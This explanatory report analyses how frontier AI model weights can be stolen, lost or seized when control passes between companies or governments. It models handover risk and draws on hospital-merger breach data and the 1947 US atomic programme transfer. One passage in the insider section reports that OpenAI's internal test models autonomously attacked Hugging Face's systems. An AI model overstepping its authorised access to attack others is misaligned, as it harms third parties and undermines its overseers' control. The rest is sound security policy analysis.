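# Loss, theft and seizure of frontier AI when control passes between institutions

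## What is handed over, and the ways it can be lost

A frontier AI system is one that matches or surpasses the most capable systems of its time. A few companies build and run nearly all of these systems, but control can pass to others. One company can buy another, or a state can take over a company's project. If a state already runs a project, an election can put it under new leaders. States might one day place a system under an international body.

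A handover is the whole process of transferring control, from the first planning to the end of the old holder's access. The cutover is the moment in the handover when the right to decide how the system is used passes from the old holder to the new one. The window is the part of the handover in which the chance of loss is higher than it was before the handover began. It can start before the cutover or continue after it. For example, engineers may start leaving at the first rumour of a sale, and an old account may still work months after the signing.

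Very few handovers of this size have taken place, so most of what anyone can say about them relies on analogies with nuclear weapons, corporate mergers and changes of government.

### The parts of a system

The core of a frontier system is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, says a thief would want them before anything else because they hold the result of the money, data and improvements in method that went into training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. To run a stolen model, a thief then needs only computing power and the architecture, the structure the model had before training began. RAND put the cost of computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief might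 be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

A new holder who wants to keep the system running, and to build its successor, needs a good deal more than the weights.

| Part | What it is | How it reaches a new holder | What the old holder still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Files of learned numbers, terabytes in size | By copying | Everything, until it deletes its copies |
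| Algorithmic insights | Methods and know-how for building better models | Partly by copying documents, partly in people's heads | Whatever its remaining staff remember |
| Code | Programs that train, run and monitor the model | By copying | Everything, until it deletes its copies |
| Computing clusters | Buildings full of specialised chips, with their power supply | By a change of owner or tenant, usually on the spot | Nothing, once the title or lease passes |
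| Credentials | Passwords, cryptographic keys and accounts | The new holder issues fresh ones | Working access, until somebody cancels it |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers, security personnel | By persuasion | Anyone who declines to go |

The algorithmic insights are in some ways harder to guard than the weights. RAND makes this point about architecture, which is a much smaller piece of information than the weights, so an engineer can remember it. Many people also need to know the architecture to do their jobs. Few need to read the raw weights, because most uses only require querying the model, and a company can build an interface that allows queries but makes copying difficult. Stolen insights can also help a rival with its own computing clusters build the next model, whereas stolen weights give it the current one.

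A contract cannot guarantee that staff will move to the new institution. A buyer can offer them money, and a state can appeal to their sense of duty, but the people most needed may still go elsewhere. A state project may also require staff to have security clearance, an official decision, made after an investigation, that a person may have access to secrets. Some of the engineers who built a system might not get it.

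### Why nobody can recall a copy

When a thief copies a file, the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Recovering a stolen painting takes it away from the thief, but investigators who find and destroy a copied file can't know whether it was the only copy. Even a thief who hands over an empty disk can't prove that there isn't a copy on another one.

The size of frontier weights gives some protection before a theft, because, as RAND reasonably assumes, it makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or block. But the protection is weaker than "terabytes" may suggest, since a steady connection of one gigabit per second can transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours.

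Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, and developers now release new models every few weeks. The weights' capacity for harm probably fades more slowly. A model that can find flaws in software or help with a weapon keeps that ability as it ages, even if defences improve.

### Custody and command authority

Custody is physical or technical possession of the weights, or of the keys that unlock them. Command authority is the recognised right to decide how the system is used. The difference hardly matters in normal times, because the administrators who hold the keys do what the executives tell them. But a handover can replace the executives without replacing the administrators, or the reverse.

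A bill that Representative Ted Lieu sponsored in July 2026 would give the Department of Homeland Security limited command authority without custody. The department could order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The company would keep the machines and the passwords, so the order would take effect only when someone at the company carried it out. A night-shift administrator who can start the model but has no right to decide what it does has custody without command authority.

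Several people can share custody. A two-person rule forbids anyone to carry out a given action alone. Threshold custody builds a similar restraint into the key that unlocks the weights. Engineers split the key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them unlock the weights and fewer reveal nothing about the key. With five shares and a threshold of three, two corrupt holders learn nothing by pooling their shares, and if two shares are lost, the other three still work. Dual-key custody uses two shares and requires both. It also prevents anyone from acting alone, but losing either share makes the key useless.

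### Theft, loss and seizure

Theft means that someone with no right to the system copies or takes it. A spy who sends the weights to a foreign intelligence agency commits theft, even though the company's own service may keep running normally.

Loss means that the responsible institution no longer knows where every copy or credential is, or can no longer use the system. Suppose a company buys a smaller one and, a year later, no one can say whether a backup in a closed cloud account still exists. The company knows of no theft, but it can't rule one out. Or suppose the only engineer who held the key resigns and the new owner is left with terabytes of files it can't open.

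Seizure means taking control of the system, by force, law or inside access, against the wishes of its rightful holder. For example, a group of executives might change the administrator passwords the night before a sale completes and refuse to give them up. Seizure tends to be obvious to the victim, unlike most thefts, but it can be hard to classify because the parties often dispute who the rightful holder is. A government that takes over an unwilling company under an emergency statute will regard itself as the lawful new holder, and the company may dispute this in court. Until a court rules, the staff have to decide whose instructions to follow.

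An insider is anyone with legitimate access who misuses it, and by 2026 the definition has to cover AI agents as well as people. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where users share AI models, reported that an AI acting on its own had attacked its systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted within days that the attackers were its own models. They were outsiders to Hugging Face but resembled insiders at OpenAI, because OpenAI had set them running for internal testing and they used that position to attack someone else. Any institution that takes over a frontier lab is likely to take over agents like these along with the lab's human staff.

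### Four kinds of handover

A handover between companies may be a merger, an asset purchase or a sale out of bankruptcy. Custody and command authority usually both pass to the buyer, which generally wants the staff too. There are many precedents in ordinary business, but few involved an asset nearly as dangerous if copied.

A government might take control of a company's AI by buying the firm, signing a contract for exclusive control, or compelling the transfer by law. How much has to move depends on the method. When the US government took over the railways at the end of 1917, the railway companies' own employees kept running the trains. A government could treat an AI company the same way, leaving the clusters and engineers in place and changing only who gives the orders. It could also copy the weights into its own facilities, but it would then have a second site to guard and would need to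 delete the copies left at the company's site.

Custody may not change when one government replaces another. A US president's authority passes to the successor at noon on 20 January, a time everyone knows years ahead, and no file has to leave its building. Senior officials change over the following weeks and months. Confusion about who may give orders is a much greater risk here than the creation of extra copies.

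The handover from a state to an international body has the least historical precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union objected, and the authority was never created. A similar body for AI would presumably have several member governments, each with a claim to a say and wanting its own people close to the system, so there would be many possible insiders from the start.

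Real cases won't always fit these headings. In 1947, for example, the US Army passed the atomic bomb programme to a civilian commission, and both were part of the same government.

### Security levels

How likely a theft is depends on who is trying and how well the holder guards the weights. RAND first sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, treating the categories as thresholds along a continuum, and then defined five security levels (SL) to match:

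- SL1 is protection that can probably stop amateurs.
- SL2 can probably stop professional but opportunistic attackers, who make a moderate effort or don't single out this target.
- SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 can probably stop most routine operations by the leading state intelligence services.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

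A security level applies to a particular set-up, not to the model inside it. The same weights can be at SL3 in one institution and at SL2 in the next, or at both levels at once if both institutions hold a copy.

### What the public record holds

In 2024, RAND counted one leading model known to have leaked irretrievably, or two on a looser reading. The first was Meta's LLaMA, in early 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the files for anyone to download. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had received early access. Two cases are a very small sample, and neither company protected its model as strictly as a state secret. But in both cases the files leaked from a party the owner had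 chosen to give them to, and many handovers consist of giving the files to another party.

As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading lab's closed weights. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a victim who still has the original may not know it was copied. A company that does know may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers, and an intelligence agency may do so to protect its sources. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider "evidence dilemma" that includes cases like this. Evidence about the risks of AI emerges slowly, so governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

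There is much more public evidence of distillation, which people sometimes also call theft. In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the outputs. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

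A firm that distils a model gets an imitation rather than the weights. The imitation may be good on the kinds of question the firm asked and worse elsewhere, and the firm has to pay to train it. The victim can watch the traffic and close the accounts. Distillation happens wherever a model answers questions from the public, so a transfer changes that risk only if it opens new channels to the model. The risk of weight theft, by contrast, depends directly on how many copies, sites and people a transfer adds.

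### Access that is already opening

Partial handovers of frontier labs have been agreed or proposed in the United States. In these, an outsider gains a view of the system or a share of command authority, and the company keeps the rest. No full handover to a state is under way.

The mildest form of handover is already routine. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that frontier developers work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate models before release.

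A second opening for loss or theft comes from the accord that the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) concluded in September 2026. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them. The accord's four commitments had no dates until early December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the pledges remained voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. The dated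 commitments also don't specify how much access auditors will have to the model weights, and an auditor who checks whether controls exist may not need any access to the model.

The SAFE AI Act, proposed by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The evaluators would therefore work with systems that neither the public nor foreign intelligence services had yet seen. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and the text of a discussion draft on 2 December. It is not law, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If that delay applies to the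 evaluators, they could hardly start before the middle of 2028. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, giving access to private bodies instead of government staff.

An older Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes furthest towards a transfer of custody. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal unveiled it in 2025, and it would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Developers would have to supply whatever the programme requested, including code, training data, architecture and model weights, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Each request for the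 weights could give a department that had not built the model a second complete copy, while the company went on running the first.

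## How a handover raises the chance of loss

A handover gives thieves a second complete copy to target, and it helps them in other ways too. A simple model shows how these effects combine and when moving a system to a safer institution is worth the risk of the move. The model counts both theft and seizure as losses, because either one ends the rightful holder's sole control of the system.

### From attempts to chances

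Let *a*(*t*) be the number of serious attempts on the system per year at time *t*, and *p*(*t*) the chance that any one of them succeeds. The rate of loss is the product:

*h*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) × *p*(*t*)

If a lab faces two serious attempts a year and each has a 2% chance of success, *h* is 0.04 a year. The same calculation covers accidents if each chance to mislay a copy counts as an attempt.

To turn the rate into a chance, divide the period into very short intervals. The system survives an interval of length d*t* with probability 1 − *h*(*t*) d*t*, which is almost exactly exp(−*h*(*t*) d*t*). It has to survive every interval, so the probabilities multiply and their exponents add up. The chance of at least one loss is therefore

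*P* = 1 − exp(−∫ *h*(*t*) d*t*)

When the rate is constant, the integral is the rate times the number of years. The chance of *at least one* loss matters most because nobody can recall a copy, so the first theft causes most of the damage. The formula assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. An attacker who fails may learn from it and do better next time, which the formula can represent only through a higher *p*.

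### How a handover moves both factors

During a handover, two sets of people and systems have access to the model at once, so attackers have more employees to bribe and more machines to probe. Suppose the rate of theft is 0.04 a year for the old holder and 0.01 for the new one. While both hold a complete copy, the combined rate is 0.05 a year, even if staff at both are as careful as before.

A handover raises the chance of loss because routine checks lapse and alarms become harder to interpret. The administrator who normally reviews the access logs may be busy setting up new accounts, and the manager who would have noticed a problem may be looking for another job. A transfer of several terabytes at three in the morning would normally be a good reason to wake somebody up. During a migration, engineers move terabytes on purpose, so the person on duty can easily mistake a theft for part of the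 reorganisation.

Attackers who know when a handover will happen can make more attempts during it, and they can raise the chance that one succeeds by saving their best attempt for when the defenders are busiest.

Because *h* is a product, modest changes in its factors multiply. Suppose the second copy multiplies the rate by 1.25, as above. If attackers also make 1.5 times as many attempts, and each attempt is 1.6 times as likely to succeed, the rate triples.

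### When a safer holder repays the risk

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rate of loss at a frontier lab. If the normal rate is 0.04 a year, the integral of the rate over six months is 0.02, and the chance of a loss is 1 − exp(−0.02), or 2.0%. If a six-month handover triples the rate, the integral is 0.06 and the chance is 5.8%.

The new holder may be safer, in which case the extra risk is a price paid once for a lower rate afterwards. Let *h*₀ be the old holder's normal rate, *h*₁ the new holder's, *d* the length of the handover in years and *m* the multiple by which the handover raises the rate. By a time *T* after the handover ends, the integral is *h*₀(*d* + *T*) if the system stays where it was and *m*·*h*₀·*d* + *h*₁·*T* if it moves. Setting the two equal and solving for *T* gives

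*T* = (*m* − 1)·*h*₀·*d* / (*h*₀ − *h*₁)

If the handover triples the rate of loss and the new holder's rate is 0.01 a year, a system that moved and one that stayed reach the same cumulative chance of loss 1.33 years (0.04 / 0.03) after the handover ends. That chance, counted from the start of the handover, is 7.1%. Five years after the handover ends, it is 10.4% for the system that moved and 19.7% for the one that stayed.

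| New holder's rate per year | Years to repay if the rate doubles | If it triples | If it rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.04 or more | Never | Never | Never |

The last row follows from the denominator. If the new holder is no safer than the old one, there is no yearly reduction in risk to offset the risk added by the move. There is also no reduction if the old holder keeps a working copy, because the rate after the move is then at least 0.04 + 0.01, which is higher than before however well the new holder guards its own copy.

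A faster handover helps only if it doesn't reduce care. Halving the handover to three months halves the time needed to offset the added risk, but the gain disappears if the rush raises the risk multiple from three to five. The weights that moved may be well out of date after 1.33 years, so the move is worthwhile mainly if the new holder will also guard the weights that replace them.

### Breaches around hospital mergers

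There have been too few AI handovers to measure directly how much a handover multiplies the chance of loss. Hospital mergers can serve as a substitute, because they are common and US law requires hospitals to report data breaches. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, matched merger records from 2009 to 2022 with the breach reports that the Department of Health and Human Services published from 2010 to 2022. She looked at the period from one year before the parties signed the final deal to one year after.

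Clement compared the hospitals in each deal with hospitals whose deals closed at least two years later, rather than with all other hospitals, because hospitals that attract a buyer may be unusual. For a merger signed on 31 July 2010, for example, the comparison group is every merger signed on or after 31 July 2012, observed over the same two years. She combined these comparisons into one dataset and estimated the effect of merging, allowing for lasting differences between hospitals and for changes over time.

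| Type of breach | Hospitals merging later | Hospitals merging now | Estimated effect, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches | 3.2% | 6.1% | +4.2 (1.6) |
| Hacking, whole window | 0.52% | 2.60% | +3.6 (1.4) |
| Hacking, year before signing | 0.14% | 1.41% | +2.0 (0.9) |
| Hacking, year after signing | 0.38% | 1.19% | +1.6 (0.7) |
| Insider misconduct | 2.70% | 3.46% | +0.6 (0.7) |

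The chance of a breach roughly doubled, but the 95% interval around the main estimate is wide, from about 1 to 7 percentage points. In the model's terms, the raw percentages imply a multiple of about 1.9 for all breaches and 5 for hacking. The tripling in the worked example lies between these, so it is not implausible.

The rise before signing is the most interesting result for AI handovers. Clement attributes it mainly to news of the deal, from which hackers learn that the buyer has money and that one attack may soon reach two organisations. She also mentions outside auditors, whose visits give hackers a chance to steal credentials, and technology chiefs who expect to lose their jobs and stop fixing things. Incompatible software can't explain the rise, because the hospitals had not yet begun to join their computer systems. In the median deal, Google searches grew fastest 17 months before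 closing, so the risk may rise long before anyone moves a file.

The effect was clearest among the buyers (+3.3 points) and was not statistically significant for the acquired hospitals on their own (+1.3 points, with a standard error of 1.2). "Misconduct", which in this study includes improper access as well as records that staff lost, stole or threw away carelessly, also showed no statistically significant rise. The hospital data are therefore much better evidence about outside attackers than about insiders or mislaid copies.

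The timing is also uncertain. Clement had the dates of reports, not of intrusions, and could not rule out that hospitals delayed reports around the signing. For 2018 to 2022 she estimated a much larger rise in hacking, of 11.3 points, but one of her tables places 10.7 of those points after the signing and another places them before it. The finding that the two-year window is dangerous still holds, including when the window extends to three years after signing (+3.5 points). In the recent data, it is much less certain how much of the danger comes before the signing and how much comes after.

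### Attackers who follow the news

In *Ransomware Actors Use Significant Financial Events and Stock Valuation to Facilitate Targeting* (2021), the FBI judged it "very likely" that ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, use mergers to choose and pressure victims. Intruders often get in with malware sent out in bulk, then look around to see what the access is worth. An approaching merger can prompt the group to attack, or to change the timing of an extortion it has already prepared.

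Between March and July 2020, ransomware hit at least three listed US companies during merger negotiations, two of which were private. Three cases can't show that merging companies are attacked more often without a count of those that weren't attacked. Deal deadlines also help extortionists in a way they don't help spies, because a company about to close a deal will pay to keep an attack quiet. But an intruder who is already inside and waiting is just as much a problem for a lab, and a check at cutover may come too late to keep them out.

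A group that the security company FireEye called FIN4 sought information about the deals themselves. Fortune (2014) reported that from mid-2013 it targeted more than 100 organisations, all of them listed companies or their advisers. According to the FireEye report quoted by SecurityWeek, it once targeted people at five organisations in the same acquisition several months before their part in the talks became public. The group presumably wanted to trade on what it learned, though FireEye did not know whether anyone had done so (Finkle 2014, for Reuters). FIN4 is therefore weak evidence that defences drop during a merger. It is better evidence that the date of a handover may not stay secret, and that each extra party gives attackers another way in. FTF News reports that FIN4 apparently used a mailbox it controlled at one advisory firm to send a malicious email to a second firm advising the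 same client.

Elections also attract attackers. Less than six hours after Donald Trump became president-elect in November 2016, hackers sent five waves of phishing emails, which trick people into opening malicious files, to US think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. Some of the emails promised the truth about election rigging. Volexity's *PowerDuke* (2016) attributes them to the Dukes, also known as Cozy Bear, a group linked to the earlier breach of the Democratic National Committee. The targets included people at RAND and the State Department, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-linked DNC hackers launched wave of cyberattacks hours after Trump victory*.

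The same group had been targeting think tanks heavily since July 2015 and had sent several waves of emails in August 2016, which weakens the case that this attack was timed to a change of government. The FBI's *Advanced Persistent Threat Targets US Public and Private Sector Entities* (2016) also dates the phishing campaigns it describes from August. The election gave the group a new subject for its phishing emails, but it is unclear whether the election made the group try harder. Volexity's chief executive told Krebs on Security (2016) that the firm had no specific insight into how well the emails had worked.

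### How far the evidence carries

A handover may raise *a* less for an AI lab than a merger does for a hospital. A merger announcement may bring a hospital to the attention of criminals who had never heard of it, but every capable intelligence service already knows where the frontier labs are. A state that already gives a lab top priority can't do much more when it hears of a handover. More of the danger would then have to come from *p*, through confused staff and unreliable alarms.

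The pattern extends beyond hospitals. Liang, Srinivas and Xue (2025), in *How Mergers and Acquisitions Increase Data Breaches*, followed 5,072 listed US firms from 2004 to 2021 and found that firms making more acquisitions had more breaches. The increase was larger when the two firms were in different lines of business and when the media covered the deal heavily. Srinivas (2023), in *From Convergence to Compromise*, also found a higher risk in cross-border mergers, especially between firms from different institutional settings. A transfer from a company to a state would be highly publicised and would involve very different institutions, so these results suggest, by analogy, a higher risk of a breach.

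Size may account for part of this. A firm that keeps buying others gets bigger, and larger hospitals have a greater risk of breaches, according to Security Magazine's *Risk of Data Breaches at Hospitals is Greater at Larger Facilities* (2017). A rise in risk caused by size would be permanent rather than limited to the period around a handover. Size also can't explain the extra hacking that Clement found before signing, because the hospitals had not yet combined.

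Firms that merge may also differ from other firms beforehand. Lattanzio and Taillard, in *M&A and Cybersecurity Risk*, found that listed US firms with *low* cybersecurity risk, as judged from their public disclosures, are more likely to merge. If the same were true of hospitals, this would make the effect of merging look smaller, not larger. Clement's comparison with later mergers removes much of the problem, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. She found no sign that the trends diverged before the mergers of 2018 and 2019, but could not test the assumption directly.

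The most important objection for handovers is that a reorganisation may uncover old breaches rather than cause new ones, because buyers audit what they buy. In a survey by the security association ISC2, 57% of respondents said that an acquirer they worked with had been surprised to learn of an unreported breach during an audit, according to PubKGroup. Yahoo disclosed very large old breaches while Verizon was buying its internet business, and the price fell by $350 million. Marriott inherited an old breach when it bought the Starwood hotel company.

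Clement replies that reports did not surge just before signing, and that ransomware, which is hard to hide, accounts for over a third of the rise in hacking in the preceding year. The ransomware evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with all her controls included, the estimated rise before signing is 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.5, which is not statistically significant. Some of the breaches in the window are probably old.

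When deciding on a handover, though, breaches that predate it count against the old holder, because they mean that its normal rate was higher than anyone thought and that the handover raised it by a smaller factor. If the true normal rate in the worked example is 0.06 instead of 0.04, and the rate during the handover is still 0.12, the multiple falls from three to two. A new holder with a rate of 0.01 then offsets the added risk in 0.6 years instead of 1.33.

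## The transfer of the US atomic program to civilians in 1947

Old breaches also did political damage when they surfaced after the US atomic programme had passed from the Army to civilians. At midnight on 31 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over from the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organisation that had built the atomic bomb. People leaving the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had already taken secret papers and a vial of plutonium. The Commission learned of these thefts months or years later, and took much of the blame.

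The fullest account is *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the Commission's official history. Hewlett and Duncan had complete access to the Commission's files and report that it asked for no changes except to protect classified information. But they worked for the Commission, which could bias them where they judge between it and the Army.

President Truman's *Executive Order 9816* (Office of the Federal Register, 1946) transferred all fissionable material, all atomic weapons, the plants, the technical information and the contracts to the Commission. The District's civilian employees were transferred too, and its military staff stayed on loan. Each government agency had to give the Commission an inventory of what it transferred, but the order left the agency and the Commission to agree on the inventory's form and detail.

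Hewlett and Duncan count more than 2,000 military staff, 4,000 civilian government employees and 38,000 contractor employees in the program, spread over thirteen states. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Congress* (1947) gives a higher figure for contractor employees, more than 50,000. Nearly all of these people kept doing the same work in the same place, so the handover was simpler than one that moves a system to new premises.

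The Atomic Energy Commission had very little time to prepare for the transfer. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946 but didn't name the five commissioners until late October. They first met on 13 November, seven weeks before the transfer, and spent two of those weeks touring the plants while the Army ran the programme. When the transfer took effect, the general manager, Carroll Wilson, had no more than a dozen staff of his own. Hewlett and Duncan think the programme would have collapsed that January without the Army officers who ran the local offices, most of whom were expecting new postings.

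The Senate had also not yet confirmed the commissioners. Hearings on the chairman, David Lilienthal, and his colleagues began in late January and took up most of their attention. The Senate did not confirm them until April, so for three months the people with command authority did not know whether they would keep it.

### A new law without the machinery to carry it out

During the war the Army decided for itself whom to trust with atomic secrets. The FBI was not responsible for investigating the project's staff until 1947, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme. The new Act required a full FBI investigation of every new employee and everyone the Commission inherited from the Army.

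General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, told Lilienthal in November 1946 that wartime pressure had forced him to hire some people with questionable backgrounds. He thought the new rule would give the Commission a good reason to dismiss them. The Commission was reluctant to begin its work by dismissing people who had helped to build the bomb. It also had no criteria for judging them, and some of these cases were still open because they were hard to judge.

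One of Groves's intelligence officers drafted a short directive that would have started FBI investigations of new employees on 13 January 1947 and left the inherited staff for later. Even this was too ambitious, and on 7 January the security officers from the field offices met in Washington and agreed to keep using the Army's procedures until the Commission had its own.

The Commission issued its first formal security regulation on 14 February. It required a "Q" clearance for every Commission employee and every contractor employee with access to secret data, which meant a full FBI investigation before they started work. Contractor employees without such access could start at once, and the FBI checked its files on them afterwards.

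Thomas Jones, who had been Groves's security officer at Los Alamos, ran the system for the Commission. He expected each investigation to take four weeks, but thousands of questionnaires came in from the field, and the time stretched to six weeks or more. The Commission then had to evaluate the FBI's findings, and it had not yet set up a panel to do so. Wilson had proposed a list of candidates for director of security on 21 January, but the leading candidate declined in late March and others also turned the job down. Jones, who had little experience managing at that level, became acting director. The Commission appointed an admiral as director in August.

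Two lawyers who reviewed the system that summer, Archibald Alexander and Robert Finley, estimated that the Commission would have to process 74,000 clearances in 1947. That was well above the number of people it had inherited, presumably because staff turned over and contractors were hiring. If the forms had arrived evenly through the year, about 1,400 would have come in each week. If each took four weeks to process, about 5,700 people would have been waiting at any one time, or about 8,500 if each took six weeks.

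Alexander and Finley expected only 250 of the 74,000 cases, about one in 300, to involve damaging information, but these few took up much of the commissioners' time. In late July and early August they personally considered thirteen of the inherited cases. They cleared three people, refused six and put off the other four. Earlier in the summer, one employee at the Brookhaven laboratory had already been suspended for four months while waiting for a decision. The delays kept trustworthy people from their work and left the Commission unsure, seven months after the transfer, whether it could trust some of the staff it had taken over.

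The delays also kept the Army's old clearances in use for longer. In the first weeks, Wilson allowed his personnel director to hire former Manhattan District employees without an FBI investigation if a full one proved impractical. People vetted only by the Army were the easiest to hire, although the new law treated that vetting as insufficient.

Keeping the Army's rules was probably still better than having none while the new ones were being developed. The published record does not connect any theft with the backlog, and the thefts that caused the 1947 scandal were already more than a year old.

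### Souvenirs from Los Alamos

In March 1946 two Army sergeants at Los Alamos, Alexander Von der Luft and Ernest Wallis, took highly classified information about the bomb home as souvenirs. Nobody at the laboratory appears to have noticed. On 30 April 1947 the FBI told the Commission's security staff that it had received a tip about missing documents. A check of the files confirmed the loss and led to the two men. Von der Luft, by then a student at Princeton, helped the FBI recover the papers.

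News of the theft spread slowly even inside the Commission. Lilienthal heard of it on 5 June, five weeks after the FBI's notice, and told the Joint Committee on 17 June. The public learned of it in July, when neither suspect had yet been arrested and Von der Luft had gone to Canada. Prosecutors couldn't charge the pair under the Atomic Energy Act because Truman had signed it nearly five months after the theft, so they had to use general laws about removing government records.

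Sanford Simons, a research scientist at Los Alamos, took a small glass vial of plutonium in 1946 and left the laboratory that July. According to *The Plutonium Collector* (Smith, 2014), the vial had been on his desk for some time and no one had asked for it back. He hid it under his house near Denver, out of his children's reach. In 1950 he let slip to a friend that he had plutonium, someone told the FBI, and agents arrested him. They also found several pieces of uranium in a dresser drawer. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

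Simons told reporters that in 1946 there had been "no real check-up on what was taken out of the place". He was awaiting trial and had reason to make his crime sound casual, but nobody came looking for the plutonium for four years, which supports his account.

Better vetting would probably not have stopped the sergeants. The Army had checked both men carefully before it sent them to Los Alamos in 1944, according to Time's *Atomic Souvenirs*. They weren't spies, and an FBI investigation might well have cleared them too. A search at the gate or a regular count of the papers would have been more likely to stop them.

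Both thefts happened under the Army, before the Act that created the Commission. Most of Los Alamos's well-known scientists had left in 1945, and the Army was reluctant to do much more than maintain the laboratory until Congress decided who should run it. Hewlett and Duncan write that uncertainty and lack of purpose wore down morale across the laboratories in the eighteen months after Hiroshima. If that uncertainty made theft easier, the risk had risen at least nine months before the transfer. This would fit the hospital mergers, where hacking rose in the year before the parties signed.

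The end of the war could explain the two cases from 1946 equally well, though. Soldiers and scientists were going home in large numbers, and people leaving a famous wartime project might want a souvenir regardless of who would run it next. The two cases also can't show that losses had become more frequent, because nobody knows how many papers or samples left Los Alamos unnoticed between 1943 and 1945.

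### The campaign to give the programme back to the Army

The thefts became dangerous to the Commission because many people in Congress and the armed forces had never wanted civilians to control the bomb. One was Representative J. Parnell Thomas, chairman of the House Un-American Activities Committee. In May 1947 he published a magazine article claiming that the Russians could now go to the Patent Office and read most of the atomic patents the Army had kept secret during the war. In June he followed it with an attack on security at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the programme had two big production plants and a research laboratory. He called the production plants "heavily infested" with "Communist suspects" and concluded that Congress should repeal the Act and return the programme to the Army. Six bills to do this were already before Congress.

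Thomas had gathered his material on a visit to Oak Ridge in February 1947, some weeks after the transfer. He or his investigator obtained information from the files of employees whom the Commission was finding hard to clear, which was itself a breach. Walter Williams, who was running Oak Ridge for the Commission, never established exactly how Thomas got the information. He concluded that the Commission needed its own people in the key posts at its field offices. Lilienthal ruled that members of Congress could visit the sites only with Washington's permission and without companions.

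The Joint Committee sent two of its own investigators to Oak Ridge. They didn't find the glaring failures that Thomas had described, but they wanted more guards, replacements for the dilapidated wartime fences and the dismissal of about fifteen laboratory employees. Lilienthal had inherited all of these problems from Groves, but by June the Commission had been responsible for the fences for five months.

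On 9 July the *New York Sun* reported under a banner headline that someone had stolen secret atomic bomb data from Oak Ridge. Hewlett and Duncan suspect that the reporter had combined Thomas's article with a few details of the sergeants' case and gossip from the Joint Committee. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, the Republican who chaired the committee, denied that anything important was missing from Oak Ridge. To explain where the story came from, he had to reveal the real theft at Los Alamos. The next day, newspapers hostile to the Commission reported two thefts.

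In late 1946 the Commission asked the Manhattan District for a complete inventory of its property, including secret documents. The Army replied that it had no comprehensive inventory and could not possibly finish one before the transfer, so the Commission settled for lists of the weapons and fissionable material. Seven months later it had custody of millions of documents and only a partial list of them. When an unnamed senior official told the press that secret papers were missing from Oak Ridge, the Commission could not simply deny the story, because it did not know what it had. Its new security officer there was unwilling to say that no papers were missing.

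Lilienthal explained this to the Joint Committee on 22 July. Some documents were missing at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Chicago, and thousands more had probably been burned without anyone recording it. He had no evidence that anyone had illegally removed any of them, apart from the sergeants' papers. The explanation calmed the committee but did not entirely clear the Commission, because some of the untraceable documents dated from after January 1947, when the Commission was responsible for tracking them.

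The list of fissionable material that the Commission did receive also had a gap. Simons's vial was under his house by then, and evidently no one found it through the list.

The Commission's relations with the Army also broke down. The War Department had given Groves a seat on the Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed forces dealt with the Commission. By mid-July Lilienthal was convinced that Groves had been talking to Thomas and the press, and asked the Secretary of War to replace him. Hewlett and Duncan offer no proof that Groves had done so. But the suspicion shows a difficulty with keeping the previous holder involved during a handover, since the Commission needed the Army's knowledge and some of the people who had it wanted the programme back.

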